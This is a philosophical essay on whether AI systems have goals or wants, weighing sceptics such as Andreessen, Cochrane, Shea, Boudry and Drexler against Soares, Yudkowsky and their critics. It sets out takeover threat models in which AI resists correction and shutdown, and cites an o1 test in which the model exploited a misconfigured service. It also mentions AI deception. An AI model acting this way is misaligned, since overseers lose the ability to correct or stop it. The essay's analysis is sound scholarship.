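The weak point in Unger's case is its assumption that ordinary words are like "nacknick". "Nacknick" is contradictory because he wrote the tolerance rule into its definition. Children hear about people who want to score or to catch a train, and work out the rest from those examples. Nobody teaches them that anything slightly different from a thing with a goal must have one too. When speakers go along a series case by case, they stop applying the word at some point, which they would never do if they followed Unger's rule.

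Unger accepts that if he is right, nobody exists to state his argument or understand it, and he takes this paradox to show how far-reaching the argument is. Grim observes in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously* that such arguments count against tables and people, including Unger himself, as well as against heaps and baldness, which we might manage without.

Nihilism lets an optimist about AI say that AI systems have no goals, but he must also say that humans have none. On this view a burglar has no goals, yet he still goes round to the back when he finds the front door locked. So even if a machine has no goals in this sense, it may not give up when someone gets in its way. To discuss whether it will, a nihilist would need a new word for whatever people have and thermostats lack. Some machines would be borderline cases of that word, and people would then argue about whether it applied to AI.

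## "Not alive, so no goals": Andreessen, Cochrane, Shea and Boudry

A person can deny that AI systems have goals without denying that people have them. They usually do this by claiming a difference in kind, so that no number of small improvements would give a thermostat goals, or at least not goals like a person's. This argument doesn't rely on the tolerance premise, so pointing to a smooth series of machines between a thermostat and a person doesn't refute it. But anyone who makes it has to say what the difference is and why goals depend on it.

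### The toaster

In his 2023 manifesto *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, quotes his claim that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". Andreessen says AI is a machine and will no more come to life than a toaster will.

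The remark depends on the premise that only living things have goals, which past experience doesn't establish. The premise sounds right because, for most of history, everything that anyone had seen pursue a goal was alive. But everything that played chess was also alive until people built machines that could play it in the twentieth century.

A toaster is a clear case of something without goals. If a slice of bread jams, the toaster goes on heating it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that break an objective into sub-goals, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Comparing AI to a toaster was easier to accept in 2023, when most people knew AI as chatbots, but even then the comparison placed AI at the toaster's end of the series without examining where it belonged. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going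 Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of AI cognition, use the "Just an X" sceptic as their first example of a gap in the method of such debates. Saying that AI is just a machine doesn't settle whether it has goals until someone shows that no machine has goals, just as saying that a person is just a great many cells doesn't show that people lack them.

Companies are a further problem for the argument that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present an interview with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the view that corporations and nation-states are goal-directed agents. An airline is not alive, yet it may cut its fares until a rival gives up a route, and try something else if the rival stays. Andreessen could reply that an airline consists of living people. But that would mean something that isn't alive can have goals as long as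 living people run it, and living people run AI systems too.

### Aims that people set

The philosopher Tom Cochrane reverses this last point and argues that an AI system has no goals of its own because of the people behind it. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he begins by complaining that the dispute over whether AI is conscious leaves out the question of whether it has mental states at all. Theories of consciousness mostly explain how conscious mental states differ from unconscious ones, so they assume that the system has mental states. Franz Brentano held in the 1870s that every mental state is about something. Cochrane adds that perceiving or thinking about a thing is something we do, an attempt to pick out part of the world. If a mental state is a task that someone performs to reach a goal, then whether AI has a mind depends on whether it has its own goals.

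Cochrane says a thermostat fails this test because it regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. A book contains words about the world but does not have the goal of referring to anything. For him, a program counts as an agent only if its goals don't depend on a human's. He accepts that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he thinks these are "literally meaningless" apart from the aims people set. He compares them to moves in football, where running past a defender makes sense only as part of trying to score, and scoring is just a ball crossing a line unless somebody is playing a game.

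This shows less than it seems to, because a system may pursue a sub-goal even if that sub-goal makes no sense apart from a human aim. Suppose a winger runs at a defender just after the referee has abandoned the match, before either player has heard the whistle. The run can no longer lead to a score, but the winger is still trying to get past and the defender still has to stop him.

The requirement that no human stand behind the goal also seems too strict. When a doctor orders a blood sample, the nurse's search for a vein makes sense only given the doctor's aim, but nobody infers that the nurse has no goals. Cochrane would presumably say that she follows the order for reasons of her own, such as her wages or her patients. That is a sensible answer, but it implies that having goals depends much more on whether she cares about anything than on where the order came from.

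Cochrane says that a genuine agent has goals in order to promote things it cares about, as when a hungry person goes to a bakery for a sandwich. In his view, living things can generate such goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. AI has no such connection to life, so he thinks it is unlikely to care about anything independently.

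The astrophysicist Adam Frank draws the line in much the same place. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, Frank (2026) describes autonomous agents as self-creating and self-maintaining, and says they make their own goals and act on their own behalf. He borrows a contrast between a logic of control and a logic of autonomy from the neurobiologist Francisco Varela. In the logic of control, an engineer looks at a thing from outside and asks what it consists of and how its parts interact. Frank thinks the contrast affects how scientists should frame the question of whether AI systems are agents.

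Animals plausibly came to care about things because they die if they don't eat, but this leaves open whether caring could start in some other way. People also care about things that do their bodies no good. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and her goal is as genuine as that of a man buying a sandwich. Cochrane could rightly reply that she owes her ability to care to being a living creature. He would still need to show that nothing else could produce that ability, and his word "unlikely" suggests that he doesn't claim to have shown it.

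Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also starts from AI's dependence on people but reaches a narrower conclusion. She accepts that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense that they identify and pursue goals, but argues that they cannot be morally responsible for what they do because they rely on human goals and values that designers have built in. Dependence on human aims supports this conclusion better than it supports Cochrane's, because it bears much more on who should answer for the damage than on whether the system was trying to do anything.

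### Purposes of the agent's own

The philosopher Nicholas Shea denies less than Andreessen or Cochrane do. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, he says that a rock or a glacier has no purposes and is only one cause among others. He argues that living things and AI agents both have purposes, but of fundamentally different kinds. Biological agents have purposes of their own, whereas AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside.

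Shea says that purposes of one's own arise in the natural world "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that nothing of this sort happens in current AI. An owl roughly illustrates how purpose and behaviour might support each other. Catching voles keeps the owl alive to catch more, so its hunting helps explain why it still exists, and nobody else has to want the voles caught. A coding agent, by contrast, fixes a bug because a customer wants it fixed, and keeps running because the customer pays for it.

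Shea admits that citing biology as the difference between human and artificial intelligence can seem parochial. He replies that organisms may not always be the only things with purposes of their own. Only living things have them now, but AI systems could come to have them too, and he sees "tiny hints" of movement in that direction already. He also stresses that developers could instead make AI systems into more and more powerful tools, while humans and other organisms remain the only source of purpose. The "(yet)" in his title is therefore partly a forecast and partly a warning that people have a choice.

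If there is a path, some systems along it will presumably be borderline cases. The two ends can still differ in kind, just as colonies differ in kind from independent countries even though Canada went from one to the other by stages.

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, says that agency comes in degrees. He says systems become more agentive as they get better at representing various goals, calculating how to achieve them, and keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified around a purpose. Engineers would have to supply this unity through design or training, which he thinks most accounts of AI agency have overlooked. It seems to follow that a system could become highly agentive even if all its purposes came from somebody else.

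### Two concepts of a goal

Maarten Boudry, who defended the use of distinctions with borderline cases, replies in *What Does AI Want?* to three scholars who had warned that AI systems might evolve out of human control. He argues that almost all scenarios of AI domination rest on the unstated assumption that AI systems will be agents with drives like ours, an objection Séb Krier of Google shares. Boudry blames an accident of language that gives two very different concepts the same word, "goal".

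Boudry asks what AI wants and answers "nothing much". He describes an evolved creature's goals as bundles of drives that it cannot bargain away and that stay the same across contexts. They come with a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation. A digital system's goals, in his view, are programmed targets that are short-sighted, narrow and dependent on context, and they involve no self and no desire to preserve one.

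Boudry's argument that AI systems lack goals does not depend on whether they are conscious. He counts a moth's deceptive wing markings as real deception, even though the moth has no idea that it is deceiving anyone. His reason is that genes that make a moth harder to catch become more common in later generations, so something has a stake in the outcome. How well a language model deceives people once it is in use has no effect on its future propagation. He therefore thinks that such a model shows only the appearance of deception, as a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feelings.

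Boudry takes part of his evidence from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Boudry says he came across Drexler's essay only recently and that the two had reached many of the same conclusions independently.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, starts from the principle that the selection process determines what survives. Natural selection works on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no more offspring, so all its other abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In AI development, training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers keep the architectures, training procedures and data that produce useful systems. Neither process targets an individual system's own persistence.

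It may even be unclear what would persist. Drexler points out that a single application can involve dozens of models that each start up for a brief task, with no lasting entity uniting them. Copies of a system can also share what each has learned, so the knowledge can survive without any individual surviving. He calls the usual result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it a prompt or a role. He compares AI development to breeding cattle for docility, which makes them less fit for life in the wild.

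The argument's weak point is that it infers the traits developers get from the traits they select for. If coffee helps students pass exams, a university that selects those who pass will favour coffee drinkers without intending to. Similarly, a model trained on long tasks might learn to avoid interruptions, because interrupted tasks earn poor scores.

Drexler accepts something like this in a note. Systems can come to behave in goal-directed or self-preserving ways through reinforcement learning (training by reward in an environment), imitation of the people in their training data, architectures that keep a goal in place, or economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" because it comes from particular conditions and design choices rather than from capability as such. The distinction matters to him because training, design and governance can reduce a contingent risk, whereas a drive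 at the foundation of the system would be harder to counter.

The note is a problem for Boudry's argument, which describes only one route to autonomous drives, natural selection in the wild over millions of rounds of reproduction. Drexler lists several others, and companies already use reinforcement learning and human writing to build their models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. That may be so, but language models learned from human writing, which includes those stories.

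"Goal" is also probably not ambiguous in the way Boudry suggests. Linguists test for ambiguity by using a word once where two meanings are needed. "The bank was muddy and charged two per cent interest" sounds like a joke because "bank" can't have both meanings at once. "The fox and the coding agent both failed to reach their goals" doesn't sound like a joke. The test isn't decisive, but it suggests that "goal" is a general word covering very different things, as "vehicle" covers prams and lorries. If so, an AI system's programmed goals are goals, just as prams are vehicles. Boudry's main point still holds, though. Having a goal doesn't imply wanting to live, just as being a vehicle doesn't imply having an engine.

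Each of Boudry's two descriptions also combines several features that don't always occur together. A person's goal of finishing a crossword is narrow and short-lived, and she will drop it if the phone rings. A honeybee dies after stinging a bear, so this evolved behaviour doesn't preserve the bee. An AI agent that worked for a month with a lasting memory would have a programmed target without being short-sighted. One reader told Boudry that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this duration is doubling about every seven months. Another cited the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by a system running OpenAI's models. Neither reader showed that AI has evolved drives, but a system may lack both evolved drives and the narrow, short-sighted targets that Boudry contrasts with them.

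### Blurred lines

Life, self-maintenance, natural selection and purposes of one's own all have borderline cases. Biologists have long disagreed about whether viruses are alive, and some people even dispute whether AI is. Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, argues that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. If Haseltine is right, Andreessen's remark gives no reason to deny that AI has goals. This is odd, because we would have learned nothing new about how AI systems behave.

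It can be unclear whether even a simple thing maintains itself. A candle flame keeps itself going to a modest degree by melting the wax that feeds it. It is also unclear whether a data centre would maintain itself if its software ordered spare parts and paid the electricity bill but technicians still had to fit the parts.

Selection is a harder case, because some creatures may have goals without the right history. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) discusses engineered beings that have never existed before and have no history of selection. He explains them by appealing to patterns outside the physical world, and he wants to erase the distinction between organisms and machines. Both claims are contentious, but the examples are useful without them. If such a creature swam towards food and went round an obstacle to reach it, most people would say it was trying to get the food. Boudry could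 answer that its cells descend from evolved organisms, but then he would have to say how much of a creature's ancestry natural selection must have shaped for it to have goals.

Sheepdogs are an awkward case for Shea's distinction. Shepherds bred them to herd, which looks like an imposed purpose. But a sheepdog will also round up children when nobody has asked it to, and then the purpose seems to be the dog's own.

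None of this refutes the four denials. Anyone who used the candle to reject the distinction between a fox and a pocket calculator would commit the continuum fallacy. Vagueness is more of a problem for someone who needs AI systems to remain clear non-cases. A fox's abilities change very slowly, but developers change AI systems every few months, so a verdict about last year's systems may not hold for next year's.

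Biologists also disagree about agency and purpose in living things. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, rejects both concepts for that science. If he is right, philosophers cannot borrow natural purpose from evolutionary theory and have to defend it themselves. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, working out what would happen if it did one thing or another. This definition does not depend on life or ancestry, so both natural and artificial systems can qualify.

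### The case for desires

Goldstein and Levinstein instead start with what leading theories require for a system to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and check whether language models meet those requirements. The theories generally require internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have such representations, but leave open whether they have such dispositions.

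One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because the probe might have found a pattern that the model never used, the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which suggests that it used a representation of the board to choose them.

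Goldstein and Levinstein's treatment of selection bears directly on Boudry's argument. On some theories, a mental state gets its content from what natural selection shaped it to do. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because toads with that state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's states content in a similar way, since it keeps the settings that reduce the model's errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and adjustments in training are not, because in both cases we can make sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Boudry and Drexler can accept most of this. They disagree with Goldstein and Levinstein about what training selects for, since earlier versions of a language model only had to predict well and didn't have to survive as a toad's ancestors did.

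For desires, they quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that a desire for something is a disposition to do whatever would probably achieve it, supposing that one's beliefs are correct. Coding agents seem to fit this account, because they act on what they take to be the state of the code to satisfy the user's specification, and they often write a plan and follow it.

Goldstein and Levinstein then give reasons for caution. They say that users set the agents' goals and that current agents start each session from a blank slate. The agents' behaviour may come from competing influences, with no clear order among their goals. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious objection. In reply, they suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that an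 instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, the varied behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

Their caution about who sets the goals seems misplaced on Stalnaker's definition, which requires a disposition to bring something about, whatever its source. Instability is a much better objection, because a system that pursues different things whenever someone rephrases the question lacks that disposition. Researchers can also measure instability by varying the prompts.

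Goldstein and Levinstein accept that their conditions come in degrees, and that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them to some extent. But they think the case for language models is significantly stronger, because language models meet the conditions to a higher degree. Comparing two positions on a continuum this way is sensible because it doesn't require a cut-off.

### What would count as having goals

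Someone who denies that AI has goals but won't say what would change their mind is evading the question. Andreessen's remark comes closest to this. On his premise, an AI system would have goals if it came alive, but he rules that out by comparing AI to a toaster, and he doesn't say how to tell a living machine from a merely capable one.

Cochrane, Shea and Boudry do better than Andreessen. Cochrane requires goals that don't depend on a human. Shea has to revise his verdict if AI systems progress far enough. Boudry says that selection in the wild could produce systems with drives and an instinct for self-preservation. But his condition concerns a system's history, so no behaviour in a laboratory could meet it. When his critics reply that deception already emerges from training, he can say that it only looks like deception. He is entitled to define the word this way, as long as he doesn't use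 the definition to predict what a system will do.

The charge that writers switch between "it has only programmed goals" and "it has none" has some merit, though mostly for their headlines. Boudry writes that AI systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them, which allows that they want something, but he heads the passage with the claim that "goals" are not goals. Drexler says in his title that AI systems don't want anything, but he writes in the text that they can behave in goal-directed ways and even pursue survival-oriented goals. His title is much stronger than the claim he defends, while Shea's title matches his argument.

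Boudry makes a more serious mistake when he says that AI systems will "sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who says much the same about a superintelligent AI. This describes a model that nobody has switched on. Its inactivity doesn't show that it will be safe once it is running, just as a missile's inactivity in its silo doesn't show that it will be safe after launch.

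Whether a system waits for instructions also depends on how people set it up. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that ran language models in a continuous cycle with a lasting memory and no assigned task. The agents acted anyway, and their behaviour fell into three patterns that recurred across runs. The researchers attribute these patterns to training data and architecture, and do not take them as signs of self-awareness. The result doesn't show that the models wanted anything, and the researchers had supplied the cycle that kept them running. But adding such a cycle is easy, so waiting for a prompt is a weak safeguard.

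### Danger from imposed purposes

Suppose a navy fires a homing torpedo and it locks on to a hospital ship. Everyone in this debate would agree that the torpedo has no purpose of its own. It still turns when the ship turns, and the people on board are no safer because its purpose came from the navy.

Shea says that current AI systems lack purposes of their own "even when they start pursuing non-aligned goals", meaning goals that conflict with what people want. Such goals can arise because people impose purposes on AI through training and instructions, which may produce something different from what they intended. His argument is therefore no reason to think that current AI is safe, and he doesn't present it as one.

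The difference between imposed purposes and an agent's own matters more for other questions, including AI ethics and AI welfare, which Shea mentions. Whether a system has purposes of its own is relevant to whether switching it off would wrong it, but predicting whether it will resist requires knowing how it behaves. Noema's *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (2026) cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of spectators at a cricket match who cannot see team spirit as a separate thing alongside the players and their actions. Ryle thought that people make a similar mistake when they look for a mind behind behaviour. His view of minds is controversial, but behaviour may be enough for predicting danger.

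Drexler has a better argument for reassurance. He points out that the pessimist's argument that AI systems will try to stay in operation and acquire resources applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them. Many people forget this condition, and he thinks responsive systems need not meet it.

But a long assignment may come close to meeting that requirement while it lasts. An agent told to keep a shop's website running over Christmas cannot do so if someone switches it off, so until January its instructions give it much the same reason to avoid being switched off as a drive to survive would. Finding out whether real agents act on such reasons takes experiments, because no account of where their goals came from can settle it.

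To limit this risk, Drexler would divide the work. Some models would draft plans, others would evaluate them and help people choose, and others would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. He says this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them. He is more worried about AI systems that become very good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms did so when companies optimised them for engagement, and they also produced addiction and polarisation. AI systems of this kind would do harm by serving the purposes people had given them.

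## "Wanting" defined by behaviour: Soares, Yudkowsky and their critics

If behaviour is enough to predict danger, a pessimist can define wanting by behaviour alone and set aside where a system's purposes came from. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, did this in 2023. He defined an AI system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system or whether that resembles a person's feeling of desire.

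Soares's example, which he credits loosely to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself into the wall. People might then start talking about its goals, even if they had no opinion about its mechanism.

The two blenders behave identically when someone puts in apples and presses the button, and differ only when something goes wrong. Making one smoothie is therefore not evidence for or against wanting. To find out whether a system wants something in this sense, an experimenter has to obstruct it repeatedly and in different ways.

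Soares doesn't say how many starting points or obstacles are enough, so his definition is vague, which he accepts. He says that acting as though one wants things is a matter of degree, and that even a chess program does it to some extent, because it steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

### Long tasks

At the time, some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when those who had predicted agents would admit their mistake. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. Surprises come up during a long task in a large and unfamiliar world. If each one sends a system off after something else, the system won't reach its original target. A system that reliably finishes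 such tasks must therefore keep returning to its target, which is wanting by Soares's definition. He thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without starting to want more.

He admits that the connection seems almost tautological to him. This makes it hard to deny, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it. If people already know that an AI finishes its tasks, they learn nothing about whether it will let anyone switch it off from hearing that it "wants" to finish them.

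Soares and Yudkowsky restated the definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose third chapter argues that AI systems learn to want things as they become more capable. In *Learning to Want*, their online supplement to the chapter, they explain that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and staying "focused, targeted, and driven", whether or not it has desires or feelings like a person's. They also mention anticipating obstacles, which requires a little more than the 2023 definition did. A hiker can get past locked gates by climbing each one as he reaches it, but to anticipate them he has to look at the map beforehand.

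Their evidence includes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to retrieve a secret string from a protected machine, but a fault had stopped the machine from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control service and used it to start a new copy of the machine with a command that printed the string. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that o1 was trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack, and conclude that driven behaviour comes automatically. The episode is a good example of wanting in their sense, because o1 got past an obstacle that nobody had planned. But o1 sought the string because that was its assigned task, and it worked around a fault, not a person who objected.

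The definition has persuaded at least one doubter, the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls telling Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was unclear whether AI had any. He now uses "wants" to mean only outward behaviour that people can reasonably regard as fulfilling aims. According to Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%" and treats the probability that it wants to kill us as a separate matter.

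### From wanting to resistance

Soares and Yudkowsky need to get from this modest sense of "wants" to the conclusion that AI systems will displace humanity. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Soares and Yudkowsky both helped write, gives an outline for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence to behave in goal-oriented ways and to pursue the wrong goals, and they think building one like that would be lethally dangerous. With Soares's definition filled in, the argument goes roughly as follows.

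1. Companies will build AI systems that succeed at very hard, long tasks.
2. A system that succeeds at such tasks wants things.
3. Some of what it wants will differ from what its developers intended.
4. It will be more likely to get what it wants if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its aims.
5. It will therefore treat people who try to correct it as obstacles, and look for ways past them.
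6. A capable enough system will get past them, and humans will lose control of the future.

To support the premise about companies, Yudkowsky and Soares compare three medical problems. Alzheimer's disease might be curable with a fairly simple drug, so an AI might find the cure without much persistence. Cancer seems more likely to need a system that understands large parts of human biology. They think curing ageing would surely take a persistent and strategic one, and they expect companies to keep pushing towards problems like ageing. None of this requires any particular sense of "wants", and the next premise requires only the behavioural sense.

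Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in reply to Soares that the behavioural definition is not enough to support the premise about unintended wants. Suppose a system proposes good strategies for whatever outcome the user names and adjusts them when obstacles come up. It wants things by the behavioural definition, but the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants. Christiano thinks these arguments are persuasive here mostly because of a switch between definitions of "want".

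A good courier gets a parcel to the address on the label despite floods and road closures, and tomorrow will take another parcel somewhere else. A homing pigeon also gets past many obstacles, but it flies to its own loft whatever the label says. Both pass Soares's test because they reach a destination despite obstacles, but the argument applies only to a system that, like the pigeon, heads for its own destination whatever its instructions.

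Soares and Yudkowsky use an analogy from evolution to argue that training may produce wants that only roughly match the training target. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people separate desires for hot meals, sharp axes and popular friends instead of a single desire for descendants. These worked well enough until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Soares and Yudkowsky add that developers grow AI systems and see what comes out, rather than designing them piece by piece.

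The analogy gives a reason to expect stray wants, but it is less clear that they would outweigh a system's readiness to follow instructions. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for switching aims on request, whereas companies constantly train AI systems to do this. "Wrong" also comes in degrees. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a critique of one of the book's central arguments, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

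The next two steps rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of ends. For these steps, the system has to overcome a wider range of obstacles. One reader of Soares's essay objected that a chess program does nothing if its opponent flips over the board. The reader argued that if such a program wants to win, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world, and that if the program doesn't want to win, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

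Soares would probably reply that tasks such as curing ageing take place in a world with people in it. He describes a system that excels at such tasks as a general remover of wrenches from its plans, and says that a person who tries to shut it down is one more wrench. But a system could overcome every difficulty within a job and still stop when the client ends it. A removal crew may unscrew the banisters and hire a crane to get a piano up a narrow staircase, and still put it down when the owner says she has changed her mind. Soares's argument works only if the system treats an order to stop as another obstacle to remove.

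The 2025 essay *MIRI's The Problem hinges on diagnostic dilution* attacks this part of the argument. It says, roughly, that MIRI's writers replace a specific description, "does long tasks", with a broader one, "acts instrumentally", and then assume that what is typical of the broad class holds for the specific case. By the same reasoning, a man known to be a surgeon would probably be dangerous, because he cuts people with knives and most people who do that are dangerous. A commenter defended MIRI by arguing that things that do long tasks are the standard example of things that act instrumentally, so the replacement loses nothing relevant.

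The two sides argued over whether a man building a stadium needs to eliminate anybody who threatens the project. The commenter thought it obvious that he would benefit from getting objectors out of the way. That is true, but builders usually do this by buying people's houses or beating them at a planning inquiry. "Out of the way" covers everything from a generous offer to a murder, and the two sides disagree about how far along that range a system would go.

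To displace humanity permanently, an AI would also need a want that lasts. Another reader compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't, without fighting to stay open. A system with wants like this could pursue a task very persistently one day and be indifferent to it a few days later. Someone replied that the baker's deeper wants, for money and status, do persist. That may be true of bakers, but an AI system may not have comparable wants underlying its tasks.

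MIRI supports the last step with evidence about capability. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Being strong at Go doesn't make a program want anything outside the game, so this evidence helps only once the earlier steps have established that the system would oppose people.

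### Grace's two objections

Grace made similar complaints in 2022, before Soares published his definition. She identifies three forces that might make AI systems goal-directed: economic demand, the training process, and "coherence arguments" for agents to make their preferences consistent. She objects that the goal-directedness these forces favour may not be the kind that gives a system a zealous drive to control everything. A utility maximiser has that drive, at least for many goals, but her pseudo-agents need not seize every opportunity to bring about their outcome.

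In Grace's view, buyers like goal-directed systems because they can give the system an objective and leave it to work out the steps, which saves a person's time. However, a system that pursues an objective too thoroughly causes trouble if the buyer has described that objective slightly wrong. If extreme goal-directedness is as destructive as pessimists say, she argues, milder versions of the same trouble should put buyers off long before anyone builds a maximiser. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree.

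According to the coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards. Grace had argued in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that this creates some real pressure, partly because the agent has an incentive to reform those preferences. In 2022 she gave an example of how the reform might go wrong. An agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers, a trader can lead it from an apple to a pear, an orange, a banana and back to the apple, and collect three pence.

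The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and is now indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears. The trader can still take it through the same cycle of trades, now for two pence instead of three. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. That is a little harsh, since the agent loses less each time, but the trader can still ruin it by repeating the cycle. She suspects that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help, but doesn't claim to know.

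She suggests that if this objection is right, the world might fill up with AI systems that try to make films, direct traffic or keep Walmart profitable. The Walmart system would make strategic plans and forecast the market, but it would not invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour people designed it to follow.

Grace's other objection is that even if the forces push in the dangerous direction, their existence alone doesn't show that a disaster will happen within any particular period. That also depends on how quickly coherence pressure would change a given system, which experiments could in principle measure, and on how much goal-directedness would be enough for a disaster. Some amount would be enough, supposing that a utility maximiser would cause a disaster and a rock would not.

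Grace illustrates this with an imagined world in which most demand is for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input in some known way without trying to bring anything about. Companies that want to build AI without goals can do so easily, and the few systems as agentic as humans are a small part of the economy. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that coding agents spread during 2025 and began to automate software tasks that take hours. Demand for goal-directedness was therefore stronger than in Grace's scenario, although this doesn't settle how much of that goal-directedness would be dangerous.

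### The replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, make an argument that doesn't rely on utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, which is close to the definition Soares gave the following year. They think the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective. A system can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But if humanity as a whole can't currently achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it almost by definition has to find new and strange ways to do so. They think most of these include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

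Chess is a problem for the general claim that hard objectives lead to dangerous methods. No human can reliably beat the best programs, whose moves often look strange to grandmasters, yet those programs win without doing anything outside the game. So the claim holds only when the methods involve acting in the wider world. Most of Jenner and Treutlein's examples are of this kind, such as preventing all diseases, or winning an election against an opponent who also has a powerful AI system to place advertisements. The election example also adds to Grace's account of demand, because each side's improvement makes the other side's objective harder. Buyers in a contest may therefore want more goal-directedness than they would if nobody else had any.

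They accept Grace's point that people won't knowingly build systems that turn out badly, but they worry that people won't know. The harm might be too gradual to notice, or safety methods might work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail. They argue that although the height of the bar is unknown, people will keep building more capable systems until one clears it, and they don't say when. They concede, much as Grace had, that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than crisp quantitative arguments.

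Soares answered Grace in a few lines on Twitter. He granted that narrow systems that don't optimise for anything can exist, but said they won't matter. Grace had described the pessimist's case as the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, but Soares needs only some systems to be, provided those systems decide what happens. His claim is easier to believe, but it adds a premise about power. If one relentless system appears among thousands of mild ones, people can use the mild ones against it, and Soares would have to show that this fails.

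### Carlsmith's spectrum

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing goals, so replacing the goal would make the same engine pursue something else. In a messy system, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and local desires, and it is hard to separate what the system wants from what it believes or is good at.

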